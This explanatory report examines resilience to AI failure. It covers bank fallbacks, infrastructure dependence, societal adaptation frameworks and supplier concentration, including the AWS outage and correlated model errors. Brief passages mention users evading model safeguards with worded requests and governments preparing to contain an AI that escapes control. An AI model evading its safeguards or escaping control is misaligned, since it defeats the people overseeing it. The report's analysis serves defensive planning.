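The fourth step concerns fallbacks, and Shelby thinks firms neglect it most. Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby writes that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts only if the firm has enough people, if they can still do the work without the AI, and if they practise often enough to stay able. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional" and the component should be classed as irreducible, whatever is recorded in the register. A firm can test this by running a drill, without knowing how fast people generally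 lose such skills.

Finally, the firm adds up its reliance on each provider. One company's model might support a customer assistant, several office tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but all of them would fail together if the model did. Software that sits between the firm's applications and the model can make it easier to switch providers. UK authorities can also bring critical suppliers under direct oversight.

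### A bank without its model

Shelby's most instructive case is transaction monitoring, which means checking payments for signs of fraud or money laundering. A bank replaces an old rules engine, software that follows fixed rules such as "hold any first payment abroad above £5,000", with a machine-learning model. In an illustration with invented numbers, the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and each analyst can check 100 held payments a day.

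| Per day | Rules engine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments held for checking | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds caught, out of 1,000 | 600 | 900 |
| Analysts needed | 100 | 50 |

The model is better in every row, so the bank switches off the engine and lays off 50 analysts. Shelby would put the model in Tier 1, because the bank now has no other way to monitor payments. If the provider goes offline, the bank can let every payment through unchecked (failing open) or stop them all (failing closed). A check of the model's accuracy and fairness would not have found this problem, which came from removing the engine and the analysts.

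Suppose the bank had kept the engine and recorded it as the fallback, but still let the 50 analysts go. When the model fails, the engine holds 10,000 payments a day and the remaining staff can check 5,000. By the end of the first day 5,000 payments are waiting, which is a full day's work. Every payment that the engine holds after that waits more than 24 hours, and the delay grows by a day each day. If the bank's tolerance is 24 hours, the fallback fails after the first day, even though the engine works correctly. To stay within the tolerance, the bank could keep 50 more people trained and on call, or prepare narrower rules that hold only 5,000 payments a day and accept that they would miss more fraud.

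The calculation is different when a model degrades silently. Fraudsters change their methods, and over some weeks the number of frauds the model catches falls from 900 a day to 500. It still holds 5,000 payments a day and answers instantly, and the fall in detected fraud might even be mistaken for a fall in fraud. The bank could detect the decline by sending the model 200 known frauds every week. The rules engine catches 60% of them, so the bank should switch to it when the model's catch falls to about 60%, or 120 of the 200. Switching earlier, at 75% for example, would let more fraud through. The worse the fallback, the more wrong answers the bank has to tolerate from the model.

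With 200 cases, chance alone can move the test's result by about 7 percentage points either way, so one bad week is weak evidence that the system has got worse. The known cases also don't include a new kind of fraud until someone has lost money to it. Shelby recommends maintaining a set of rules as a possible fallback, monitoring for drift, getting assurance from the provider and having an exit plan.

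### What nobody has tried yet

Shelby's framework is a proposal illustrated with cases, and no trial shows whether firms would sort their components consistently or recover faster afterwards. The phrase "acceptable effort and time" is open to interpretation, and a manager who doesn't want to alarm the board has a reason to call a component degradable. Shelby lists the lack of measurement among the framework's limits and suggests a numerical score for substitutability.

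The paper acknowledges four other limits. A single firm can't see how many others depend on the same provider. Monitoring for degradation is much harder when the model runs on a provider's computers and may change without notice, although a bank can still test it from outside with known cases. Shelby deals only briefly with AI as a weapon, and hardly at all with an AI-enabled attack on a service that itself runs on AI. The framework is based on UK and EU rules and may not suit other countries.

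### Power and water

Outside finance, a fallback often involves pumps, cables and crews. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. AI increasingly helps run the power grid, transport and communications, but it also needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure in either could spread to the other. They expect AI to displace human workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in during a failure or to reverse the decision to rely on AI.

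Pendleton and colleagues draw a parallel with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since, and the paper urges governments and companies to act now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. The parallel is a good argument for acting early, though the internet mainly let attackers in, while an AI system can fail without an attacker. Pendleton and colleagues also compare a bank whose model fails, where someone might get an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where the power might go out and pipes run dry. This somewhat understates the harm a bank's model can cause, as the transaction-monitoring case suggests, but it is right about how quickly a failure at a utility can cause physical harm.

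Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI that copes well with ordinary, statistically predictable variation struggles with crises in which one failure sets off another. They would limit what the AI may decide alone, and they match four modes of human oversight to different sectors according to the complexity of the task, the risk and the severity of the consequences. The difficulty with crises also affects how a utility should test its fallback. A storm that causes the model to fail also keeps repair crews busy, so a drill on a calm day could make manual control look more reliable than it would be when needed.

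There is not yet a standard way to anticipate such disruptions. According to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, little is known about where operators use AI, how much they depend on it or whether they could recover without it. RAND Europe, a research institute, is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a monitoring framework. The researchers are using interviews, surveys and workshops to gather detailed evidence on energy and water, with additional analysis of food and telecommunications. The project is in progress and has no findings on how fragile any sector is.

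Its framework covers the extent of exposure to AI, the sources of fragility (such as a single vendor or staff losing skills) and the maturity of the measures that limit the damage. Separating these helps distinguish a water company that uses AI at every pumping station but practises manual control each month from one that uses it at a single station that nobody remembers how to run by hand. A survey that only counted AI systems would rank the first company as more fragile, even though it is better prepared to work without AI.

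### Registers, drills and scenario tests

The continuity view gives assessors concrete things to check. A register shows which services depend on which models, and an auditor can test it by picking a service and tracing its suppliers independently. But the register becomes outdated when a vendor adds a model. It also relies on the firm's own judgment about what it could replace, and that judgment could assume a fallback that does not exist.

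A tested fallback is stronger evidence than a written plan because observers can see whether it works. Several security chiefs told Leach that when they tested a switch for stopping AI services, some services didn't stop at once and needed a series of steps to isolate them. They would not have learned this from the plan alone. A successful drill shows only that particular people managed a particular workload on one day, so a firm should repeat it after cutting staff or changing models.

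Scenario tests can combine failures. Leach recommends an exercise in which a model fails without obvious signs, a provider has problems and managers must decide whether to suspend their AI agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test. That exercise concerns sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, so it may reveal little about whether a bank could manage without its own models.

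### Whose harm counts

A firm can pass all these tests while other people are harmed, depending on who set the tolerance and for what purpose. The PRA gives the example of a firm that looks after securities for investors. After six hours of disruption, its customers may suffer because they can't settle their trades, but the firm's own soundness is in danger only after eight. If the firm considered only its own soundness, it could let customers suffer for two hours and still be within tolerance. The FCA's rules close this gap by requiring a tolerance based on harm to clients and markets, and the PRA lets firms work to the stricter of the two. Some firms still seem unsure where these thresholds are. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026), the FCA would like them to be able to identify when harm would reach consumers and when it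 would affect the market.

A tolerance set for a whole service can also miss harm to a minority of customers. The PRA allows a tolerance that combines time with a share of normal capacity, such as no less than 90% of the service for a day. Suppose a bank's AI assistant also translates for customers who speak little English, and the contact centre that replaces it works only in English. The bank could stay within tolerance while 5% of its customers got no service. The FCA's definition is better here, since it refers to intolerable harm to "any one or more" of a firm's clients.

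A firm may also be tempted to keep a dangerous service running to stay within its tolerance. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), steps to contain an attack, such as taking systems offline, may push an important service past its tolerance. The PRA says a tolerance shouldn't force firms into inappropriate actions, but a manager facing a deadline and a supervisor may find that hard to rely on.

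This view gives the least protection to people who were never customers. If a bank's monitoring model drifts and stops flagging laundered money, payments become faster because analysts hold fewer of them. The bank's clients lose nothing, and its soundness may not suffer for years. The harm falls on the victims of the crimes that produced the money, some of them in other countries. Laws against money laundering exist partly for their sake, and a supervisor could require the bank to count missed cases as a disruption. But an impact tolerance is set for a service with identifiable users, and these victims are not among them.

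## The view that resilience is a capacity of society

A voter who believes a fake recording of a candidate has no contract with the company whose model produced it, and no firm's impact tolerance covers a distorted election. Some researchers therefore ask how well a whole society copes with harm from AI, through its schools, courts, hospitals and households, because they expect some harm to get past every safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this ability societal resilience.

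### Why some harm gets through

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling price of training a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A government can watch a few large laboratories, but it can't watch everyone who can afford a model of a given ability once that includes small firms and perhaps individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think it would be undesirable to try, though they accept that controls on whichever models are most advanced at the time may stay practical for longer.

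Safeguards built into the models are also unreliable. Some developers release models without any. Small teams can cheaply remove them from a model if they have its weights, and weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered the model to researchers. Users can also get around safeguards with carefully worded requests. Safeguards that do work also block good uses. For example, a filter that stops a model from discussing virology may hinder a terrorist but will certainly hinder students.

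Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change an AI system or limit its spread from adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI with a given set of abilities and a given spread. They describe harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and then wider damage. Adaptation works on the last three links. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into its files and sells the designs to a foreign state. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence), and keep false documents among the real ones so that the buyer can't trust the designs (remedy).

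All these measures would work equally well against a human writer, so the company doesn't need to know which model the criminal has. But this also means that much of adaptation to AI is ordinary security, and a society that neglected it before may well continue to. Bernardi and colleagues treat resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, and they don't claim that any of their example measures would succeed.

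### Measures that few people have tested

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts resilience measures by what they do to a shock.

| Function | Against AI-aided cyberattacks | Against fakes and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Resist: make the shock rarer or milder | Extra login checks and regular searches for weak points | Media literacy and rules on disclosing synthetic content |
| Absorb: keep critical functions going | Isolate infected systems while backups carry on | Detect and label fakes while the platform stays open |
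| Recover: restore normal life | Rebuild from offline copies without paying a ransom | Send corrections to the people whom the fake may have misled |
| Adapt: reduce vulnerability to the next shock | Report incidents so that others can learn from them | Make those who spread undisclosed fakes legally liable |

There is little evidence that these measures work against AI. The contributors call current efforts "uneven and largely untested", and their examples come from precedents that didn't involve AI. Responses to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is not.

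Measures in one field can also fail because of weakness in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened relatively quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. An inspector who looked only at the runways would have judged the airports resilient. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expects disruption from AI to take a similar form, with various harms spreading through society rather than one event with clear limits.

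AI can also strengthen defences. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown flaws in software, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But attackers can use similar tools to find the same flaws. According to one study the contributors cite, attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and AI may increase it. Spending on defensive AI could therefore leave a society less safe, and the contributors consider the net effect an open question.

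### Anticipating harm or coping with it

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case decades earlier in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they appear. Banning a risky drug is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can quickly invent drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience. Wildavsky thought society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but "learning from error how to bounce back in better shape" was usually the better strategy.

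To see what the argument depends on, suppose a ministry has £10 million. It can spend £1 million on each of ten known hazards and prevent them entirely, or spend all of it on general emergency capacity that halves the damage from any shock. Over the next decade, four shocks arrive, each of which would do £20 million of damage to an unprepared country.

| Shocks that were on the ministry's list | Damage after prevention | Damage after building general capacity |
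|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | £20 million | £40 million |
| 2 of 4 | £40 million | £40 million |
| 1 of 4 | £60 million | £40 million |

General capacity is better only when most shocks are surprises and the capacity is enough for society to recover. If a shock would do £10 billion of damage and general capacity halves it, the remaining £5 billion may leave a society unable to recover well enough to learn anything. Wildavsky's exception for large-scale harm is therefore important here, because people disagree about whether society would survive AI's worst failures. Bloomfield and Rushby, who turned to resilience for general-purpose models, made the same exception for irreversible harm.

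In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), RAND, the US research institute that RAND Europe is part of, applies similar reasoning to national policy. It notes that leading experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress, whether that speed is desirable and what governments should do. It recommends resilience as "the central goal of public policy". It contrasts this with doing nothing, which it thinks governments did about social media, and with the present approach of waiting to see what AI does.

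Disagreement among experts is a better reason to want measures that help in many possible futures than to make resilience the central goal. Several dangers of AI have already been identified, including tailored phishing emails and the design of pathogens, and the ministry's money may do more good preventing these. RAND's own crisis exercises at least support preparing early. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who had to respond to a fictional robot insurgency wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before the crisis. This was their opinion just after struggling through the scenario, and nobody has tested whether such preparation would have worked.

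### Resilient AI, resilient systems, resilient people

In *AI and Resilience*, Jeni Tennison describes threats to resilience at three levels. Tennison runs Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data. Resilient AI is AI that people can keep relying on, which is harder when a few companies control it.

Systems such as health services and supply chains need slack to be resilient. A hospital that fills 99% of its beds looks efficient but has little room for patients in an epidemic, and managers usually buy AI to reduce slack. The bank that laid off 50 analysts after its monitoring model improved made the mistake of removing slack. Tennison adds that resilience can be bad when a system persists with practices it ought to drop. AI that learns from past records can reproduce past discrimination, and predictive models trained on ordinary years performed poorly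 during the Covid pandemic.

Tennison writes that many people can't be resilient because they already live "on the edge", in insecure jobs or on benefits that might stop without warning. She argues that AI makes their lives more precarious when algorithms hire and fire, when automated decisions go wrong, and when self-service machines replace the staff they used to talk to. Her examples include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to the prosecution of innocent people who ran its branches, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from people on benefits. Neither used anything like today's AI models, so they are better evidence about careless automated bureaucracy than about AI. But they do show that an official system can itself be the shock, and that it can hit the people with the fewest savings and the least access to lawyers. A government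 could make its AI reliable and its hospitals robust and still leave these people worse off.

### Measuring a country

To compare societies, or to tell whether one is improving, somebody has to measure them. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt methods that disaster planners use when they have little data on past shocks. They divide a society's condition into three parts:

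- Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on online banking.
- Coping capacity is the resources and systems that help it absorb a shock, respond and recover straight afterwards, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity is the policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium and long term, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. It includes changes deep enough to transform a system.

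The assessor first defines the harm that the society should be resilient to and reasons about how it would come about. Gandhi and colleagues chose AI-aided cyberattacks and AI-aided chemical or biological attacks. The assessor then picks indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for capacities that nobody can observe directly. For example, infant mortality stands in for the population's health, and the number of developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stands in for the supply of cybersecurity professionals.

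Some of these substitutes are poor. For example, Australia has 1.8 million GitHub developers, but most programmers aren't security specialists. The categories also overlap, since a hospital bed is both a background condition and a means of coping. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing. This would have removed the overlap, but they decided that such harm would be hard to measure. They describe their choice of indicators as only indicative.

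They tried the framework on Australia with public data, and many of the figures point in opposite directions.

| Area | Looks strong | Looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (health) | 5th in the world for health-system capacity on one index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Coping (biological and chemical) | 2nd in the world for disease surveillance and reporting | Only 2 of 6 Queensland hospitals in a survey had held chemical or biological training in the past year |
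| Adaptation (cyber) | Top tier of a global cybersecurity index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 |

Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score because they had not defined how resilient a country should be or collected comparable figures for other countries. Their exercise lacked a criterion, which every assurance exercise needs. The 15% figure is more useful than the rankings because Australia had set its own requirement and most of its government bodies missed it. The weakest entry is the B-minus that the AI model Claude gave the country's plan for chemical and biological emergencies, measured against a NATO standard.

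The strongest conclusions were only that Australia may need better medical stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous biological and chemical materials, more cybersecurity staff, and better security practices in government. The assessment covered only deliberate attacks, but two of the disruptions that Gandhi and colleagues mention as background were not attacks. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for eight days and disrupted public health messages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused losses of more than a billion Australian dollars. A country could score well on the framework and still handle a day like 3 September 2026 badly.

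Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such assessments before releasing a model, for instance by making it refuse more requests from countries with weak cyber defences. This would help against local criminals but do little to stop someone in a well-defended country from using the model to attack a poorly defended one.

### Measuring a company

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, use the framework to examine how a company that deploys AI agents affects the society around it. On their account, a company adds to vulnerability when more people come to depend on its agents. It adds to coping capacity when it gives customers the means to stop an agent and repair the damage, and to adaptive capacity when it tests agents, publishes incident reports or provides tools for defence.

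They settled on 16 indicators, mostly by grouping the high-priority recommendations in a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley. Then they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 passages. They chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusual amount about AI governance, so any gaps would be more informative.

Microsoft's documents describe giving each agent a verifiable identity, recording what agents do, evaluating their abilities and selling security products that use AI. Simons and colleagues found less where a commitment would lose the company business. They found no promise of an emergency shutdown, a bug-bounty programme specifically for agents or compensation for people whom an agent harms. The word "remediation" appeared often, but usually meant fixing a security problem. Microsoft labels many high-risk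 uses "sensitive", which triggers an internal review instead of a ban. In its guidance on recommended use, Microsoft also leaves much of the responsibility for safe deployment to its customers, while in its marketing it urges them to move from AI assistants to "digital workers".

Simons and colleagues caution that public documents may omit measures a company has and describe measures it does not carry out. They therefore report a missing measure as absent from the evidence, not as absent from the company. They have not yet checked whether two people would sort the same passages in the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents.

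They conclude that Microsoft is strongest on adaptive capacity, but half of their 16 indicators measure it, so the method favoured that result. They also write that the documents don't cover rapid intervention, but their appendix lists automatic containment of security incidents and checks that stop an agent's risky actions as it works. The documents probably lack a general commitment to shut agents down. Counting mentions would also have misled them. Thresholds for dangerous abilities produced the most matches of any indicator, at 25, but Microsoft promises only "further review and mitigations" for a model in the most dangerous tier.

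### Who carries the burden

Suppose a company releases a model that makes convincing fakes easy to produce. A government committed to resilience tells schools to teach media literacy, banks to check callers' identities and voters to be suspicious. All of them must spend money or time because of a decision in which they had no part. The government doesn't ask whether the company should have released the model, because it takes the technology as given and plans only for what follows the release. When a legislature later proposes limits, the company can reply that society is already adapting. It may also fund some of the media literacy lessons, for a small fraction of what the limits would cost it.

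Simons and colleagues raise this as "a possible objection" to the way technology companies use the word in their philanthropy and in their arguments against regulation. They respond by examining what a company does for others, without rejecting the idea of resilience. Tennison supports the part about burdens, since people who are barely getting by have nothing to spare for adjusting. Outside AI, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes a similar complaint about how employers call for resilience among national-security staff. It argues that they misidentify the source of the strain and who is responsible for it.

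Opponents of regulation also appear to find the idea useful. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* cites Wildavsky to argue against expensive American rules. The institute, which campaigns for free markets, argues that because many serious risks are surprises, a society does better to grow richer and cope with them when they occur.

Bernardi and colleagues reply that adaptation complements controls on AI and doesn't replace them. They compare it with climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway, and they cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Their definition holds the development and spread of AI fixed, as the objection alleges, but only so that they can study one kind of measure at a time. Michael Mazarr of RAND also combines the two approaches in *Promoting Stability on the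 Path to Superintelligence*, where he proposes resilience alongside mutual restraint between the United States and China.

The objection applies better to other writers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend resilience partly because it would avoid disrupting American progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends resilience as "highly tractable", unlike slowing AI, which is politically contentious, or making AI reliably follow human intentions, which nobody yet knows how to do. A politician could easily take this as permission to give up on the harder tasks.

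The same paper also gives the best answer to the charge of inevitability. If an AI system got out of control, a government might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain it, which could itself do great harm. The paper recommends that society prepare for that harm. A country whose hospitals and power stations can't run without AI could hardly switch it off without serious harm, whatever its laws permit, while a country that has kept its manual controls and trained staff can still refuse the technology. This kind of resilience makes AI less inevitable, and is also what Holling meant when he advised managers to keep their options open.

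The charge about burdens is harder to settle in general because it depends on the measure. Media literacy relies on the public to adjust, while legal liability for undisclosed fakes puts the burden on those who make or spread them. Bernardi and colleagues mention that UK pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits, a form of adaptation that restricts drivers. Since liability and speed limits are both regulation, a serious resilience policy would need more rules than the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants. The objection therefore fails against the idea of resilience, but it often applies to particular programmes, including Microsoft's reliance on guidance to its customers.

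### Who pays

A voluntary programme is also likely to be too small, because the benefits of resilience spread across everyone and no single company or city gains enough to pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI developers bear only some of the costs of the risks they create, and it discusses liability, insurance, tax credits and public purchasing as ways to change this.

The largest sum the contributors mention, by far, is a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit. It covers several causes, including "technical solutions to AI resilience". The contributors give no breakdown, so $25 billion is an upper limit on what resilience might receive. They seem to treat the figure cautiously, since they summarise industry-linked funding for resilience as "tens of millions of dollars".

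| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Projects that safeguard societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research and education, including on how to mark AI-generated media |

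Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project to build computing infrastructure has pledges of $500 billion over four years. Even if the foundation spent its entire $25 billion on resilience, that would be a twentieth of the Stargate figure. The word "technical" narrows the commitment further. Better software for detecting fakes or patching flaws might qualify, but a bank's reserve of trained analysts probably wouldn't, nor would the income or legal help that would let Tennison's people on the edge withstand a wrong decision.

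## Economic resilience: does reliance on a few suppliers make AI fragile?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft fund part of the work on resilience to AI, and they are also among the few suppliers that many AI users depend on. Some argue that this dependence makes AI fragile, because one company's mistake or bankruptcy can stop thousands of organisations at once. Others reply that large suppliers are more secure and reliable than small ones, because they can pay for security specialists, engineers on call at night and data centres in several regions.

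Both sides can be right, because a shared supplier can reduce each firm's downtime while making it more likely that many firms fail at once. Suppose 100 firms each run their own server, and each server is independently down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. All 100 then move to one cloud provider that is down only 0.1% of the time. Each firm now loses under nine hours a year, so each has made a good choice. But before the move, the chance of ten or more firms being down at a given moment was less than one in a million. After it, all 100 are down together 0.1% of the time.

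If the firms sell shoes, the move was almost certainly an improvement. If they are banks, and shops can usually get by as long as most banks can take payments, the move may have left the country worse off. Supervisors worry about the second case. In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

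### Where concentration arises

Suppliers can become concentrated at four layers: chips, rented computing (the cloud), models and applications. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, had a record 72.5% of the contract-manufacturing market for chips of every kind in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of AI computing power, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Google relies less on Nvidia. It held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI. But TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

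If a chip supplier were lost, existing machines would keep running while shortages and prices grew over months, whereas a cloud failure can stop a customer's service within minutes. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Amazon 26% of a $168 billion quarterly market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 62% a year earlier and is now 61%, so Google's gain of three points came almost entirely from the other two. AI computing is more concentrated than the cloud as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed, so the shares of useful work may differ.

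Models are harder to count, because a firm may use the same model directly, through a cloud provider or inside software it has bought. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey of financial firms, the top three model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, while the top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers named. These figures are two years old, and they don't measure how much work depends on each supplier.

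Applications look like the most varied layer because thousands of companies sell them, but several vendors' products may run on the same model. The layers are also starting to merge. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI, both entered the top ten cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) quotes an analyst who describes AI laboratories as both partners and competitors of the large clouds, so a model provider may be renting its computers from a rival.

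### Why a second supplier helps less than it seems to

Finding a second supplier, the usual advice to a firm that depends on one, protects the firm less if both suppliers can fail for the same reason. Nuclear engineers met this problem in the 1970s. Two safety devices can fail together because they share something, such as a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits K. N. Fleming with the most widely used method for calculating this effect, which dates from 1975. The method divides each device's failures into those with a shared cause and those without.

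In simplified form, let p be the probability that a supplier is unavailable, the same for both suppliers, and let b be the fraction of each supplier's failures that come from a shared cause. Then

P(both fail) = bp + ((1 − b)p)².

The first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both suppliers. The second is the chance that both fail at the same time from separate causes. With p = 1%, a firm with one supplier loses about 88 hours of service a year. The table shows the loss with two suppliers.

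| Shared fraction b | P(both fail) | Time per year with neither supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 hours 28 minutes |
| 30% | 0.30% | 26 hours 43 minutes |
| 100% | 1% | 87 hours 36 minutes |

At b = 10%, the second supplier is still well worth having, since it removes almost nine-tenths of the downtime. But a firm that assumed that suppliers fail independently would expect less than an hour without service and get more than nine. A third supplier with the same shared cause would cut downtime by only another 42 minutes, because it reduces just the second term.

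Engineers estimate b from expert judgment, checklists or records of past failures. One checklist, in the safety standard IEC 61508, gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores seem arbitrary, and it wasn't designed for AI providers, so the 10% used here is only an illustration. Their advice on reducing b applies better to AI. They separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several devices to that cause, such as shared software, staff, procedures or location. A bank can't prevent a fault in a cloud provider's software, but it can avoid choosing two model providers that both run on that cloud.

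The formula also leaves out cascades, in which one failure causes the next. When a popular model goes down, its users may rush to a competitor and overload it, so several providers could fail within hours of one another without any shared fault. Several did fail that close together on 3 September 2026, but OpenAI and xAI gave other causes for their outages, and Anthropic's account wasn't detailed enough to rule out a cascade.

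### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has published a much fuller account of its own failure, which began in northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. It affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among others, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a mistake in the address list that other software uses to find DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services rely on.

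One program writes new versions of the list, and three copies of a second program install them. Amazon runs the three copies independently in separate zones for resilience. That night, one copy was unusually slow. Another copy installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer list with its old one, because it had compared the versions only once, before the delay. The faster copy deleted that old list as out of date, which left the database with no addresses. None of the copies could install another list until engineers intervened manually.

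The extra copies protected Amazon against a broken machine but exposed it to a fault in how the copies worked together. The collision could not have happened with a single copy.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. In the meantime, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connections to them. It tried to reconnect to so many that the attempts timed out and piled up, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Customers had trouble starting new servers until 1:50 p.m., so a fallback plan that relied on starting extra servers in Virginia would not have worked.

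The same account also contains evidence in favour of large suppliers. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. Few small firms could offer that. But the regions were not fully separate. Some customers elsewhere couldn't sign in to Amazon's management console, and others couldn't run database queries, because those functions still relied on Virginia. Amazon's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because its designers had prepared for a component that gave no answer, not for one that gave wrong answers.

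### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A firm may also want a second model to catch the first one's wrong answers, but this works only if the two are rarely wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since accurate models often agree because both are right.

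When 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of 12,032 questions and 349 models, most with ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors than inaccurate ones did, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

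Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the simulated firms all had the same job description, so a poor match for one was a poor match for all. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying to other firms doesn't help.

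In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They asked models which of two responses was better and compared the models' choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models are each wrong on 8% of cases, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both models are wrong on about 5%, so the second misses roughly six in ten of the first one's mistakes.

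Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Three judges at 0.56 are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Faulty labels could explain part of this, because accurate models will all seem to be wrong together wherever the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they did so with ten weaker models. For models that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could make up a large share of the apparent mistakes.

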